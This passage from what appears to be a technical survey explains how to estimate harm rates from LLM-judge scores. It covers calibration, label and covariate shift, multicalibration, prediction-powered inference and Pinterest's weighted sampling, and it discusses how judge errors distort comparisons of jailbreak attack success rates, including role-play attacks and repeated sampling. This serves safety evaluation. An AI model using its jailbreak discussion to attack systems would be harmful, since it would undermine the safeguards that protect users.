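Wu and Resnick (2024) organise the work around this decision in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. In the calibration phase, an evaluator labels part of a base dataset and fits a *calibration curve*, which gives the chance that an item is positive at each score. The curve and the scores of the whole base dataset together show how scores and labels are related in that dataset. In the extrapolation phase, the evaluator scores a new dataset without labelling it and assumes that part of that relationship has stayed the same. An evaluator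 who keeps the curve fixed estimates the rate by averaging the calibrated scores, while one who keeps the score distribution of each class fixed uses distribution matching.

The evaluator can use the scores to choose which items to label, for example by labelling an equal number from each score range. This helps when high scores are rare, and the curve stays valid because items are chosen at random within each range. But the labelled items then have a different mix of scores from the base dataset, so sensitivity and the false positive rate calculated directly from them would be wrong. The evaluator has to calculate both from the curve and the scores of the full base dataset.

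Wu and Resnick tested the calibration phase on simulated datasets of 20,000 items, with up to 2,000 labels. In the first dataset, 20.0% of items were positive. The raw scores averaged 39.7%, and the calibrated scores averaged 20.4%. Calibration worked for strong and weak classifiers, although the estimates from weak ones were less certain.

The extrapolation phase was much more sensitive to the choice of assumption:

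| Classifier | What really stayed fixed | True share | Estimate with a fixed curve | Estimate with fixed class distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Class distributions | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Weak | Class distributions | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Strong | Curve | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Weak | Curve | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

In the last row, the share had risen only from 31.2% to 33.4%, but distribution matching estimated it at 98%. The evaluator wouldn't have spotted the error from the 95% interval, which was 92% to 100%. A strong classifier gave tolerable estimates even under the wrong assumption, which is a good reason to use a better judge.

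Assuming a fixed calibration curve understates changes in the harm rate, because the estimate can't leave the range of the calibrated scores. With the two-score judge, the estimate always falls between 10% and 90%, so it would be at least 10% even if all the traffic were harmless. Assuming fixed class distributions exaggerates changes when something other than the harm rate has shifted the scores, and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

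### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. They scored the comments with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Five paid workers labelled each of 3,460 comments from August 2021, and the team used these labels to calibrate the scores for each platform.

The raw scores were far too high on all three platforms. The team estimated that about 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. But towards the end of the year, the team found Twitter/X more toxic than Reddit when it assumed a fixed calibration curve, and less toxic when it assumed fixed class distributions. The two methods' estimates differed by much more than the margins of sampling error.

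A change to Perspective API in May 2022 gave some evidence that assuming a fixed calibration curve was better than assuming fixed class distributions. The new version gave many comments much lower scores, and the team fitted a separate calibration curve for it using the same labelled comments. Estimates that assumed a fixed curve barely moved at the switch, while those that assumed fixed class distributions dropped sharply, although people on all three platforms are unlikely to have become more polite at that moment.

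An evaluator can create the same situation deliberately by running two independent judges on the same material and applying both assumptions to each. Wu and Resnick suggest preferring the assumption under which the judges' estimates agree. This check is useful, but language-model judges often make the same mistakes, so their estimates may agree and still be wrong.

How the labels come about can also help in choosing between the assumptions. A disease causes its symptoms, so patients should look much the same whether the disease is common or rare, which favours fixed class distributions. Readers judge a comment toxic because of its words, which favours a fixed curve. Either assumption can suit a harm rate, depending on what "harmful" means. If it means that a user intends to commit fraud, the intention comes first and shapes the conversation. If it means that a response contains usable instructions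 for fraud, the label depends on the text.

### When the same score means different things

Wu and Resnick point out that the calibration curve can change even under covariate shift alone, because two kinds of content with the same score can have different chances of being harmful.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about chemistry and medicine. The judge flags 10% of responses on each subject, but 90% of the flagged chemistry responses are harmful and only 10% of the flagged medical ones are. Among unflagged responses, 1.1% are harmful on both subjects. The labelled sample is half chemistry and half medicine. Then the chatbot becomes popular with nurses, and 90% of its traffic is medical:

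| | Labelled sample | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 6% | 2.8% |
| Share flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 6% | 6% |
| Average of scores calibrated overall | 6% | 6% |
| Average of scores calibrated within each subject | 6% | 2.8% |

The harm rate has more than halved, but the distribution of the scores is exactly the same. Distribution matching and expectation–maximisation would also give 6%, because they use only the scores. The Rogan–Gladen correction fails because the error rates it uses are averages over the two subjects, and the weights in those averages have changed.

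Scores calibrated separately for each subject give the right rate because, unlike the old scores, they account for the subject. A flagged chemistry response now scores 0.9 and a flagged medical one 0.1, so the average changes when the mix does.

### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* extends this to many groups at once. It requires the share of harmful items at each score to match that score within every group on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, so a single response may count as medical, French and long. A typical algorithm finds a group and a range of scores where the observed share of harmful items differs from the scores, moves those scores towards the observed share, and repeats until no large gap remains. *MCGrad* is a software tool for multicalibration across groups such as countries and types of content.

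The reason it helps can be written as one equation. Let w be how common a kind of content is in the new material divided by how common it was in the labelled population. For chemistry w is 0.2 and for medicine 1.8. Let y be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Under covariate shift, the bias of the average score on the new material is

E[s] − θ = E[w·(s − y)]

where the average on the right is over the old material. With scores calibrated only overall, the average gap s − y is −4 points for chemistry and +4 points for medicine. These cancel in the old mix, but with the new weights they leave a bias of 3.2 points. If the gap is zero within each group whose share changes, no choice of weights can produce a bias. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a general version of this result.

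The evaluator can instead weight the labelled items by w so that the labelled sample resembles the new material, but then has to estimate new weights for every population. Multicalibrated scores can be reused across populations, and *Multicalibration Boosting* cites studies in which they did at least as well as reweighting.

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, apply the idea to estimating shares. They show that corrections based on fixed error rates fail under covariate shift, and that ordinary calibration does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, but calibration given an item's features does. In their simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while that of the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to zero.

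The team also tried the method on two real problems. They estimated employment in different US states from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both. The second task is closer to judging harm, since a model may read the same kind of statement differently depending on the country. Neither task involves very rare items, however, so the results don't show how well the method would measure a harm rate of 0.1%.

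Linder and colleagues make this result conditional on the labelled data covering the main features on which the new population may differ. If the labelled sample contained no medical responses, an evaluator could not learn from it that medical flags are mostly false alarms. Evaluators therefore have to consider likely changes before collecting labels. Language and subject are obvious candidates, as are the model that wrote the response and any attack that produced it, because judge errors vary a lot with both. New slang is harder to plan for because evaluators can't label examples until it appears.

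The evaluator can also add groups based on the judge's known weaknesses. For a harm judge, one such group might be responses that open with an apology. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines groups by the suspected biases of language-model judges. It proves that multicalibration can improve a judge's verdicts as well as its probabilities, because the correction moves some scores across 0.5.

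### What multicalibration costs and doesn't cover

Calibrating within groups, or multicalibration, requires more labels than calibrating overall. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of labels grows as the permitted calibration error, ε, shrinks. For ordinary calibration, the number is roughly proportional to 1/ε². For multicalibration, it is roughly proportional to 1/ε³ if the list of groups gets longer as ε shrinks, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. If the list stays the same length, the number grows at the ordinary rate.

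An evaluator with a dozen fixed groups needs fewer labels, but still needs many when harms are rare. Suppose people label 1,000 random responses, spread evenly over ten groups, and 1% of responses in each group are harmful. Each group then has 100 labelled responses, of which one is harmful on average. A given group has a 37% chance of having no harmful responses in its sample, in which case its scores would look too high at every level. Labelling more of the high-scoring responses in each group, as in the calibration phase of Calibrate-Extrapolate, makes better use of the same number of labels.

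Multicalibration also doesn't protect against label shift, which changes how likely an item with a given score is to be harmful, even within a single group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that the resulting error differs in size between groups whose rates change by different amounts. Running the expectation–maximisation correction separately in each group, rather than once for all traffic, would capture these differences, provided label shift holds within each group and the groups are large enough.

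*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines groups by content and label together, instead of by content alone, in an attempt to cover both kinds of change. The method is meant to improve predictions on new data, so it still needs testing as a way to estimate harm rates.

### Matching the method to the change

The table assumes that the judge itself has stayed the same.

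| What has changed | What works | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common harm is (label shift) | Adjusted count, adjusted average, distribution matching; expectation–maximisation with calibrated scores | Raw count, average of calibrated scores |
| The mix of content, while each score keeps its meaning | Average of calibrated scores | Methods that assume label shift |
| The mix of content, while the same score means different things for different content | Average of multicalibrated scores, if the labels cover the content | Methods that use only the overall scores |
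| The mix of harms within the harmful class | A separate estimate for each kind of harm, if the judge can tell them apart | One correction for all harms together |
| The definition of harm | New labels | Every method that relies on the old labels |

Choosing a row is difficult because every assumption in the table concerns the link between content and harm, and the new traffic has no harm labels. An evaluator can see that medical questions have become more common or that scores have fallen, but neither observation shows which assumption holds. González and colleagues know of no general way to identify the type of shift reliably.

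Specialists can disagree about what kind of shift has occurred even when they know how a dataset was made. Chen and Su's calibration method is for classifiers trained on classes of roughly equal size and then used where a few classes dominate. They call this covariate shift, but Moreo thinks it is closer to label shift because only the class shares have changed.

A few new labels can show whether a score still means what it did before the mix changed, which even a million new scores can't show. For the two-score judge, the evaluator could label 20 randomly chosen responses that scored 0.9. If the score had kept its meaning, about 18 of them would be harmful. Under label shift, with a harm rate of 5%, only about six would be.

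## Combining judge scores with a fresh sample of human labels

If people label a random sample of the material being measured, an evaluator can use the labels to correct the estimate as well as to check whether the judge's scores still mean what they did before. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) averages the judge's scores over all items, then corrects that average using the judge's errors on the labeled sample. The evaluator doesn't have to know what kind of shift has occurred, because the sample comes from the new material.

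### Adding back the average error

Suppose a judge scores N items, and people label n items picked at random from the same population. Let y be 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. The PPI estimate is

θ ≈ (mean of s over all N items) + (mean of y − s over the n labelled items)

The mean score is off by E[s] − θ on average, and the correction averages θ − E[s], so the two cancel however bad the scores are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the prediction model. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) point out in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* that survey statisticians published an algebraically equivalent estimator in 1976.

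The example judge flagged 3,870 of 100,000 responses, and its verdicts can serve as scores of 1 and 0. Suppose people label 1,000 random responses and find 13 harmful. The judge flagged 12 of those 13, along with 33 harmless ones. The mean of y − s is (1 − 33) / 1,000, or −3.2 points, so PPI estimates a rate of 3.87% − 3.2%, or 0.67%, compared with the true rate of 1%.

Miscalibration doesn't bias this estimate, but it can make it noisy. The variance is approximately

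Var(s)/N + Var(y − s)/n

If a judge scored every item 0.2 too high, the average score would rise by 0.2, the correction would fall by 0.2, and the corrected estimate would stay the same. Errors that vary from item to item make the estimate less precise, because the average error can only be estimated roughly from 1,000 labels. With the example judge's raw verdicts, the standard error is 0.55 points. If the judge had given the calibrated scores of 0.233 and 0.001 instead, it would be 0.28 points. People would have to label almost four times as many responses to reach that precision with the raw verdicts.

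Plain PPI with this judge is therefore worse than using the 1,000 labels alone, which have a standard error of 0.31 points.

### How much weight to give the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a tuning number, λ:

θ ≈ (mean of y over the labelled items) + λ × (mean of s over all items − mean of s over the labelled items)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is close to Cov(y, s) / Var(s), which the evaluator estimates from the labelled sample. For the example judge it is 0.23, the harmful share of flagged responses (23.3%) minus the harmful share of unflagged responses (0.1%).

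In the sample above, the judge flagged 45 of 1,000 responses, or 4.5%, compared with 3.87% of all responses. By chance, the sample contains too many flagged responses, so it probably also contains too much harm. Plain PPI subtracts the full excess of 0.63 points from the labelled rate of 1.3%. But less than a quarter of flagged responses are harmful, so PPI++ subtracts only 0.14 points, giving an estimate of 1.16%.

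| Method, with 1,000 random labels and 100,000 verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.63 points |
| Plain PPI with raw verdicts | 0.55 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.31 points |
| PPI++ | 0.28 points |

PPI++ is as precise here as about 1,250 human labels alone would be, so the 100,000 judge verdicts improve precision only modestly. The judge helps more when harm is common. At a harm rate of 20%, PPI++ with the same judge would be as precise as using almost four times as many human labels alone.

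### One estimator behind several methods

Chen and colleagues show that PPI and PPI++ both approximate one ideal estimator, which replaces each score s with P(harm | s), the share of items with that score that are harmful. It averages these shares over all items and adds the average remaining error in the labelled sample. Plain PPI in effect assumes that the score already equals this share. PPI++ fits a straight line, and more flexible methods fit a curve. If the judge gives only yes/no verdicts, there are only two scores, so a straight line can match both shares exactly. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is then as precise as any method that uses only verdicts and labels can be. Maximum likelihood reaches the same precision, which is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that their method without limits on the error rates was competitive with PPI.

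Chen and colleagues also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger variance than even plain PPI when both use the same random labelled sample. In simulations where sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, so the correction divided by only 0.2, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

The team then estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat three other models on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the users' votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some comparisons, intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The team didn't report intervals based on the labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels per comparison, those would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, which is narrower than with PPI++, so these judges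 were too weak to add anything.

PPI does have one practical disadvantage: it needs a new random sample for every population, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse an old one.

### Calibrating the scores first

When a judge gives a range of scores, other calibration methods can improve on a straight line. Van der Laan and van der Laan propose calibrating the scores on the labelled sample and then averaging them over all items, labelled and unlabelled. This needs no separate correction because the fit makes the errors in the labelled sample average to zero. They prove that calibrating with a straight line is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, is then at least as precise as any other transformation that keeps the scores in order.

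In their tests on a benchmark of human preferences between answers, with 100 labels, the typical error in a model's win rate was 3.8 percentage points using labels alone and about 70 points using plain PPI on the raw scores. The PPI figure is an average over several automated evaluators, and a few with badly scaled scores caused most of the error. Linear calibration reduced the error to 3.7 points, only slightly better than labels alone. On a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, calibration reduced the squared error by about 10% compared with labels alone.

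Calibration is unreliable with too few labels. In simulations with 20 labels, 95% intervals based on isotonic regression contained the true value only 81–87% of the time. Correcting each item with a calibration fitted without it raised coverage to 91–93% but widened the intervals. Those simulations had roughly balanced outcomes, whereas at a harm rate of 1%, even 1,000 random labels would include only about ten harmful items for estimating the calibration curve.

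An evaluator who tracks dozens of harm categories may have few labels for each but many in total. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) address this situation in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. For each task (here, a harm category), they fit the calibration curve on the labels from all the other tasks, then correct the result with the task's own randomly sampled labels. If the other tasks are misleading, the estimate becomes less precise but stays correct on average.

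They used this to study whether language models answered election questions differently when told the user's race or party. They made 72 comparisons of 186 answer pairs each. For 40 pairs in each comparison, five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, for a total of 14,400 ratings. The borrowed curves gave narrower intervals than plain PPI. Because the true averages were unknown, the team checked accuracy in a separate experiment that treated one language model's ratings as the truth and another's as the judge's scores. In that experiment, tuning λ on so few labels made the intervals too narrow, so the team left λ at 1 for the human data.

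Emmenegger and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, a borrowed curve can improve on PPI++ only if the relation between scores and labels isn't a straight line. Borrowing therefore offers no such gain for judges that give only yes/no verdicts.

### Labelling risky items more often

Random labelling wastes most of its effort on rare harms, since 990 of 1,000 labels go to harmless responses. An evaluator can instead label suspicious items more often and weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If π is an item's chance of selection,

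θ ≈ (1/N) × (sum of y/π over the labelled items)

An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection gets a weight of ten because it stands for ten items. PPI can use the same weights in its correction, applying them to the human label minus the judge score (y − s) instead of to the label alone (y).

Suppose people label 500 of the example judge's 3,870 flagged responses and 500 of its 96,130 unflagged ones. Each labeled response stands for 7.74 responses in the flagged group and about 192 in the unflagged group. On average, this gives an estimate of 900 harmful responses among the flagged and 100 among the unflagged. The standard error of the estimated harm rate is 0.16 percentage points, half what it would be if people labeled 1,000 responses chosen at random. Random sampling would need about 4,000 labels to match it.

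The best items to label are those whose labels are hardest to predict, which aren't always those most likely to be harmful. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) makes an item's chance of selection proportional to the model's uncertainty about its label. For the example judge, the best split is about 350 flagged and 650 unflagged responses. The label of a flagged response is much more uncertain, but there are 25 times as many unflagged responses.

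Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4o how confident it was in its labels and used the answers to choose which texts people should label. In one test, they estimated the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles among 2,000 news texts. Using human labels alone would have taken 30% and 64% more of them, respectively, to match the precision the method reached with 500. With plain PPI, which used randomly chosen human labels, the figures were 21% and 61%, so most of the gain came from using GPT-4o's labels, not from choosing texts by confidence. Choosing by confidence made a much larger difference for other quantities, such as the effect of wording on perceived politeness.

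Selection by uncertainty works badly when the judge is confidently wrong. If a response with a one-in-10,000 chance of selection is selected and turns out to be harmful, it adds 10,000 harmful responses to the estimated total. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy and the intervals wide. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call selection by uncertainty brittle for the same reason and instead learn from the data which selection chances give the lowest variance. A simpler safeguard is to give every response a minimum chance of selection.

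### The cost of finding missed harm

That minimum must be above zero. If people label only flagged responses, no weighting can make those labels represent the unflagged ones, because the labels would be the same whether none or all of the unflagged responses were harmful. For the example judge, the overall harm rate could then be anywhere from 0.9% to 97%.

Finding the harmful items that a good judge misses takes many human labels. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and 500 of those are harmful. If 0.02% of the 999,000 unflagged conversations are also harmful, the judge misses about 200 and catches about 71% of the harmful conversations.

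An evaluator who labels 1,000 random unflagged conversations has an 82% chance of finding no harm. Finding none is compatible with up to 0.3% of unflagged conversations being harmful, or about 3,000, so the judge's sensitivity could be from 14% to 100%. Finding about 50 missed cases would take 250,000 labels. At a minute each, that is about 4,200 hours of reading, or more than two years of full-time work. The estimate of missed harm would still have a margin of error of ±28%.

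Scores help find missed cases with fewer labels if those cases scored just below the flagging threshold. If half of them were among the 1% of unflagged conversations with the highest scores, 2,500 labels there would find about 25. The other half would be as hard to find as before. Jev, the well-calibrated judge with a blind spot, confidently passed 11% of harmful responses, and its own scores would be little help in finding those. The evaluator can also use another judge, user reports or any other signal to decide what to label more often, because the weights undo the signal's effect on the average.

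### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used score-weighted sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It measures the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. If post j received C views, and Y is 1 when it violates the policy,

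θ = (sum of C·Y over all posts) / (sum of C over all posts)

One violating post with a million views counts as much as a thousand violating posts with a thousand views each, and a post that nobody saw doesn't count. Dobi and colleagues found that this view-weighted rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people don't report harmful content, especially if they were looking for it.

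Each post has a risk score, s, from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The score affects only the chance of selection, which is proportional to

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect a post's sampling weight, w. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives low-scoring posts a chance of being sampled, and posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. To draw the sample in one pass through the logs, the system gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −ln(U)/w, and keeps the posts with the smallest results.

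A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the system weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability, q = w / (sum of all w):

θ ≈ (sum of C·Y/q over the sample) / (sum of C/q over the sample)

With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel, and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). Suppose a sample has 400 posts with a score of 0.5, 100 of which violate the policy, and 600 posts with a score of 0.01, one of which does. Ignoring ε, the weights are 2 and 100. The estimate is (100 × 2 + 1 × 100) / (400 × 2 + 600 × 100), or 0.49%, although 10% of the sampled posts violate the policy.

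The system calculates the 95% interval from how much each post's weighted result differs from the overall estimate. In this example, the interval is 0.16% to 0.82%, and nearly all of its width comes from the single violating post with a low score. Pinterest also recomputes the estimate on random redraws of the day's sample and looks for days when a few posts dominate the result. Its dashboards show an effective sample size, which falls when the weights are very uneven.

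An earlier version of Dobi and colleagues' paper reports results for three unnamed policy areas. Using the risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times over sampling by views alone. The system labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day per area and should detect a week-to-week change of 5.0–6.5% in the average rate. The system alerts an employee when the change passes a set limit. Analysts can also use the same sample to compare countries, older and newer content, or search results and the home feed. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the harms are.

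### Errors in the language model's labels

Pinterest's weights remove the bias from oversampling risky posts, but the labels still come from a language model. If the true rate is 0.1% and the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double. Weighting can also magnify a single mistake. If the one low-scoring violation in the example above were a false alarm, the estimate would fall from 0.49% to 0.33%.

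Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives. Before launching a metric, they compare the model's measurements with the majority vote of three people. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. The main figure remains uncorrected. The team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's and people's measurements approaches the smallest change the system should detect. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the first condition is hard to check, because ruling out a false positive rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless items. If an unusual rise sets off an alert, the model labels the same posts again and experts review the most influential ones.

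The human checks could go into a PPI correction instead, but a daily correction would be too noisy. At the rates above, 1,000 randomly chosen human labels a day would give PPI++ a standard error of about 0.08 points, nearly as large as the true rate. Pooling 30 days of labels would reduce it to about 0.014 points. An uncorrected daily series is therefore defensible for spotting sudden changes, but a corrected monthly figure would be better for measuring how much harm there is.

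More labels from the model wouldn't solve the problem. Dobi and colleagues say that, in many policy areas, the model's mistakes and changes in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does.

### Private conversations and late labels

All of these methods require that people can label any item the system might select. A chatbot company may have promised some customers that no employee will read their conversations. If those customers account for 20% of traffic, random labels from the rest describe only the other 80%. If the harm rate is 1% in the readable conversations and 3% in the private ones, the overall rate is 1.4%, but the labels would show 1%. If a judge can score the private conversations automatically, the evaluator can extend the correction to them by assuming the judge makes the same errors on both groups. Asking users for permission to read their conversations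 doesn't remove the need for an assumption, since people who agree may use the chatbot differently from those who refuse.

Labels can also arrive too late. Human review at Pinterest took days to weeks, and a company that publishes a daily rate can't wait that long. If it applies last month's correction to today's scores, it is again assuming that the judge's errors have stayed the same. Suppose the example judge's false positive rate has since risen from 3% to 4%, while the true harm rate is still 1%. The share flagged is now 4.86%. Subtracting last month's average error of 2.87 points gives 1.99%, so the company would report that harm had nearly doubled. It can limit the damage by marking recent figures as provisional and revising them when the labels come in. Similarly, when Pinterest confirms that its language model was biased, it recalculates the rates for the affected days.

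## Comparing harm rates between models, attacks and dates

A biased judge can still show which side of a comparison has the lower harm rate if its error rates are the same on both sides, but the comparison can be badly wrong if they differ. Researchers who know that their judge is biased sometimes rely on this condition when they say that they only want a comparison, and that the safest model should still come out safest if the judge exaggerates harm for every model.

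### Equal errors

Suppose a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on models A and B. Subtracting one model's share flagged from the other's removes the floor of false alarms:

p_A − p_B = (Se + Sp − 1) × (θ_A − θ_B)

Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so the measured harm rates stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks, just as changes in a single model's harm rate do. The example judge has a J of 0.87, so it reports a true gap of 10 points as 8.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B, whose J was only 0.07 in *Safety-Flag*, would report it as 0.7 points.

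When a judge has the same error rates on both groups being compared, the gap between their harm rates is easier to correct than either rate alone. The evaluator divides the measured gap by J, and a small mistake in the false positive rate (FPR) has little effect. Assuming an FPR of 2% instead of 3% changes the example judge's J only from 0.87 to 0.88, while the same mistake doubled the corrected estimate of a 1% harm rate. Ratios are harder to correct because they depend on the rates themselves. An evaluator may know that two models' harm rates differ by half a percentage point without knowing whether the rates are 1% and 0.5% or 5% and 4.5%.

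### How the safer model can look worse

Suppose model A refuses dangerous requests with long explanations of what makes them dangerous, while model B refuses in one sentence. The judge mistakes some of model A's explanations for help.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 3% |
| Share flagged | 5.85% | 4.74% |

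Model A produces half as much harm as the other model but looks worse. A difference of only 0.9 points between the false positive rates would have made the models look equal. Collecting more responses only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. With 100,000 responses from each model, the reported gap would be 11 standard errors.

When harm is common, differences in sensitivity can also reverse the order. Suppose a role-play attack really succeeds 50% of the time and a plain request 40%, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses to both. If the judge correctly flags 70% of the harmful responses to the role-play attack but 95% of those to the plain request, the measured success rates will be 37.5% for the role-play attack and 41% for the plain request.

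Judges' error rates differ between models and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that both of their judges often flagged Claude 2.1's distinctive safe way of responding but rarely made such false positives on other models. HarmBench's developers found that attack success rates fell as models wrote longer responses. Extra text at the end seldom makes a harmful response harmless, so the judge's error rates may depend on length. Error rates can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a prompt, which may lead the model to invent things that judges mistake for success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that ranked first fell to last after a correction for precision.

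Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In the study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Unless the two judges applied different definitions of success, at least one ranked the models wrongly. Comparing rates from papers that used different judges is even riskier. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two judges scored the same 12 million completions, and one flagged 4.4% of them while the other flagged 0.3%.

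### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use clinical trials as an analogy for comparing attack success rates. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years and 40% of those on the old one do, doctors treat these percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and researchers should define what it estimates before they compare it with another.

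The definition must state exactly what counts as an undesirable response (the success criteria), and which harmful requests are of interest and how often each comes up (the goal distribution). It must also specify the conditions of the attack, such as whether the attacker can tune it on the target model, and how to combine several attempts at one goal. Together these define a probability of success. A comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions.

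One condition is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two probabilities are worth comparing. Attack studies that compare one attempt with hundreds are doing something like comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Chu and colleagues had reported that 31% of their 160 prompts succeeded on Llama 2 7B with one plain attempt each. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts unaltered, 50 times each, with a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues tested had scored 88% on this model. The judges were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent strength could have come from trying many times.

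Claims that a model is more vulnerable to one kind of harm than to another also have a coherence problem. A model may have a higher harm rate for hate speech than for adult content only because the hate speech prompts are harder to handle safely. The comparison makes sense if both sets of prompts reflect what real users ask, because the rates then describe the model's behaviour in actual use.

The other condition is *measurement validity*: the reported rate has to be an accurate measurement of the probability that the researchers defined. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate how a judge can break this condition with two systems that are equally vulnerable. Attacks succeed half the time on each, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

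| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge flags slightly too few of system A's responses and far too many of system B's. This constructed example shows that equal accuracy on both systems, a common reassurance, doesn't prevent a judge from producing a false gap of 14 points between their harm rates.

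A judge's accuracy, including the 80% figure, is how often it agrees with the success criteria, so it is undefined if researchers never state those criteria. Papers on jailbreaks seldom state them, and the omission matters most for contested harms such as stereotyping and hate speech. Two studies could report 90% and 70% accuracy for the same judge on the same responses because their labellers understood the harm differently. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues advise caution about published accuracy figures, including those they cite.

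The same judge can err differently on different models, so using one procedure throughout doesn't make a comparison valid. A valid comparison doesn't always require a single procedure either. For example, an evaluator measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but may well need separate judges for English and French. The team's main practical recommendation is to report the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack, and to correct the harm rates where the errors differ.

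### Reusing error rates from another model

Labelling responses from every model is expensive, and the Rogan–Gladen correction seems to offer a way around it: measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when those rates don't carry over. If an evaluator corrects model A's rate with error rates measured on model B, the result is off by

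[ θ_A × (Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − θ_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) ] / J_B

For the models in the earlier table, this comes to 0.99 × 2 / 0.87, or 2.3 points. The corrected harm rates are 3.3% for model A and 2.0% for model B, so the gap is still in the wrong direction and wider than before. A shared correction can never repair a reversed order, because it subtracts the same number from both models' rates and divides both by the same J, which widens any existing gap.

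Prediction-powered inference has the same problem when it uses labels from one model to estimate a rate for another. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ must be unbiased in this case, its formula reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Fiedler simulated a judge that marked answers from two models as right or wrong, where one model was five points more accurate than the other. When the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction estimated this gap less accurately than the raw verdicts did, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often. Even a 0.05 difference in J made these intervals unreliable for judges of moderate quality. PPI++ intervals, computed with labels from each model, contained the true gap close to 95% of the time throughout.

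The results on real data were worse. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, without seeing the final answers. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
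| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
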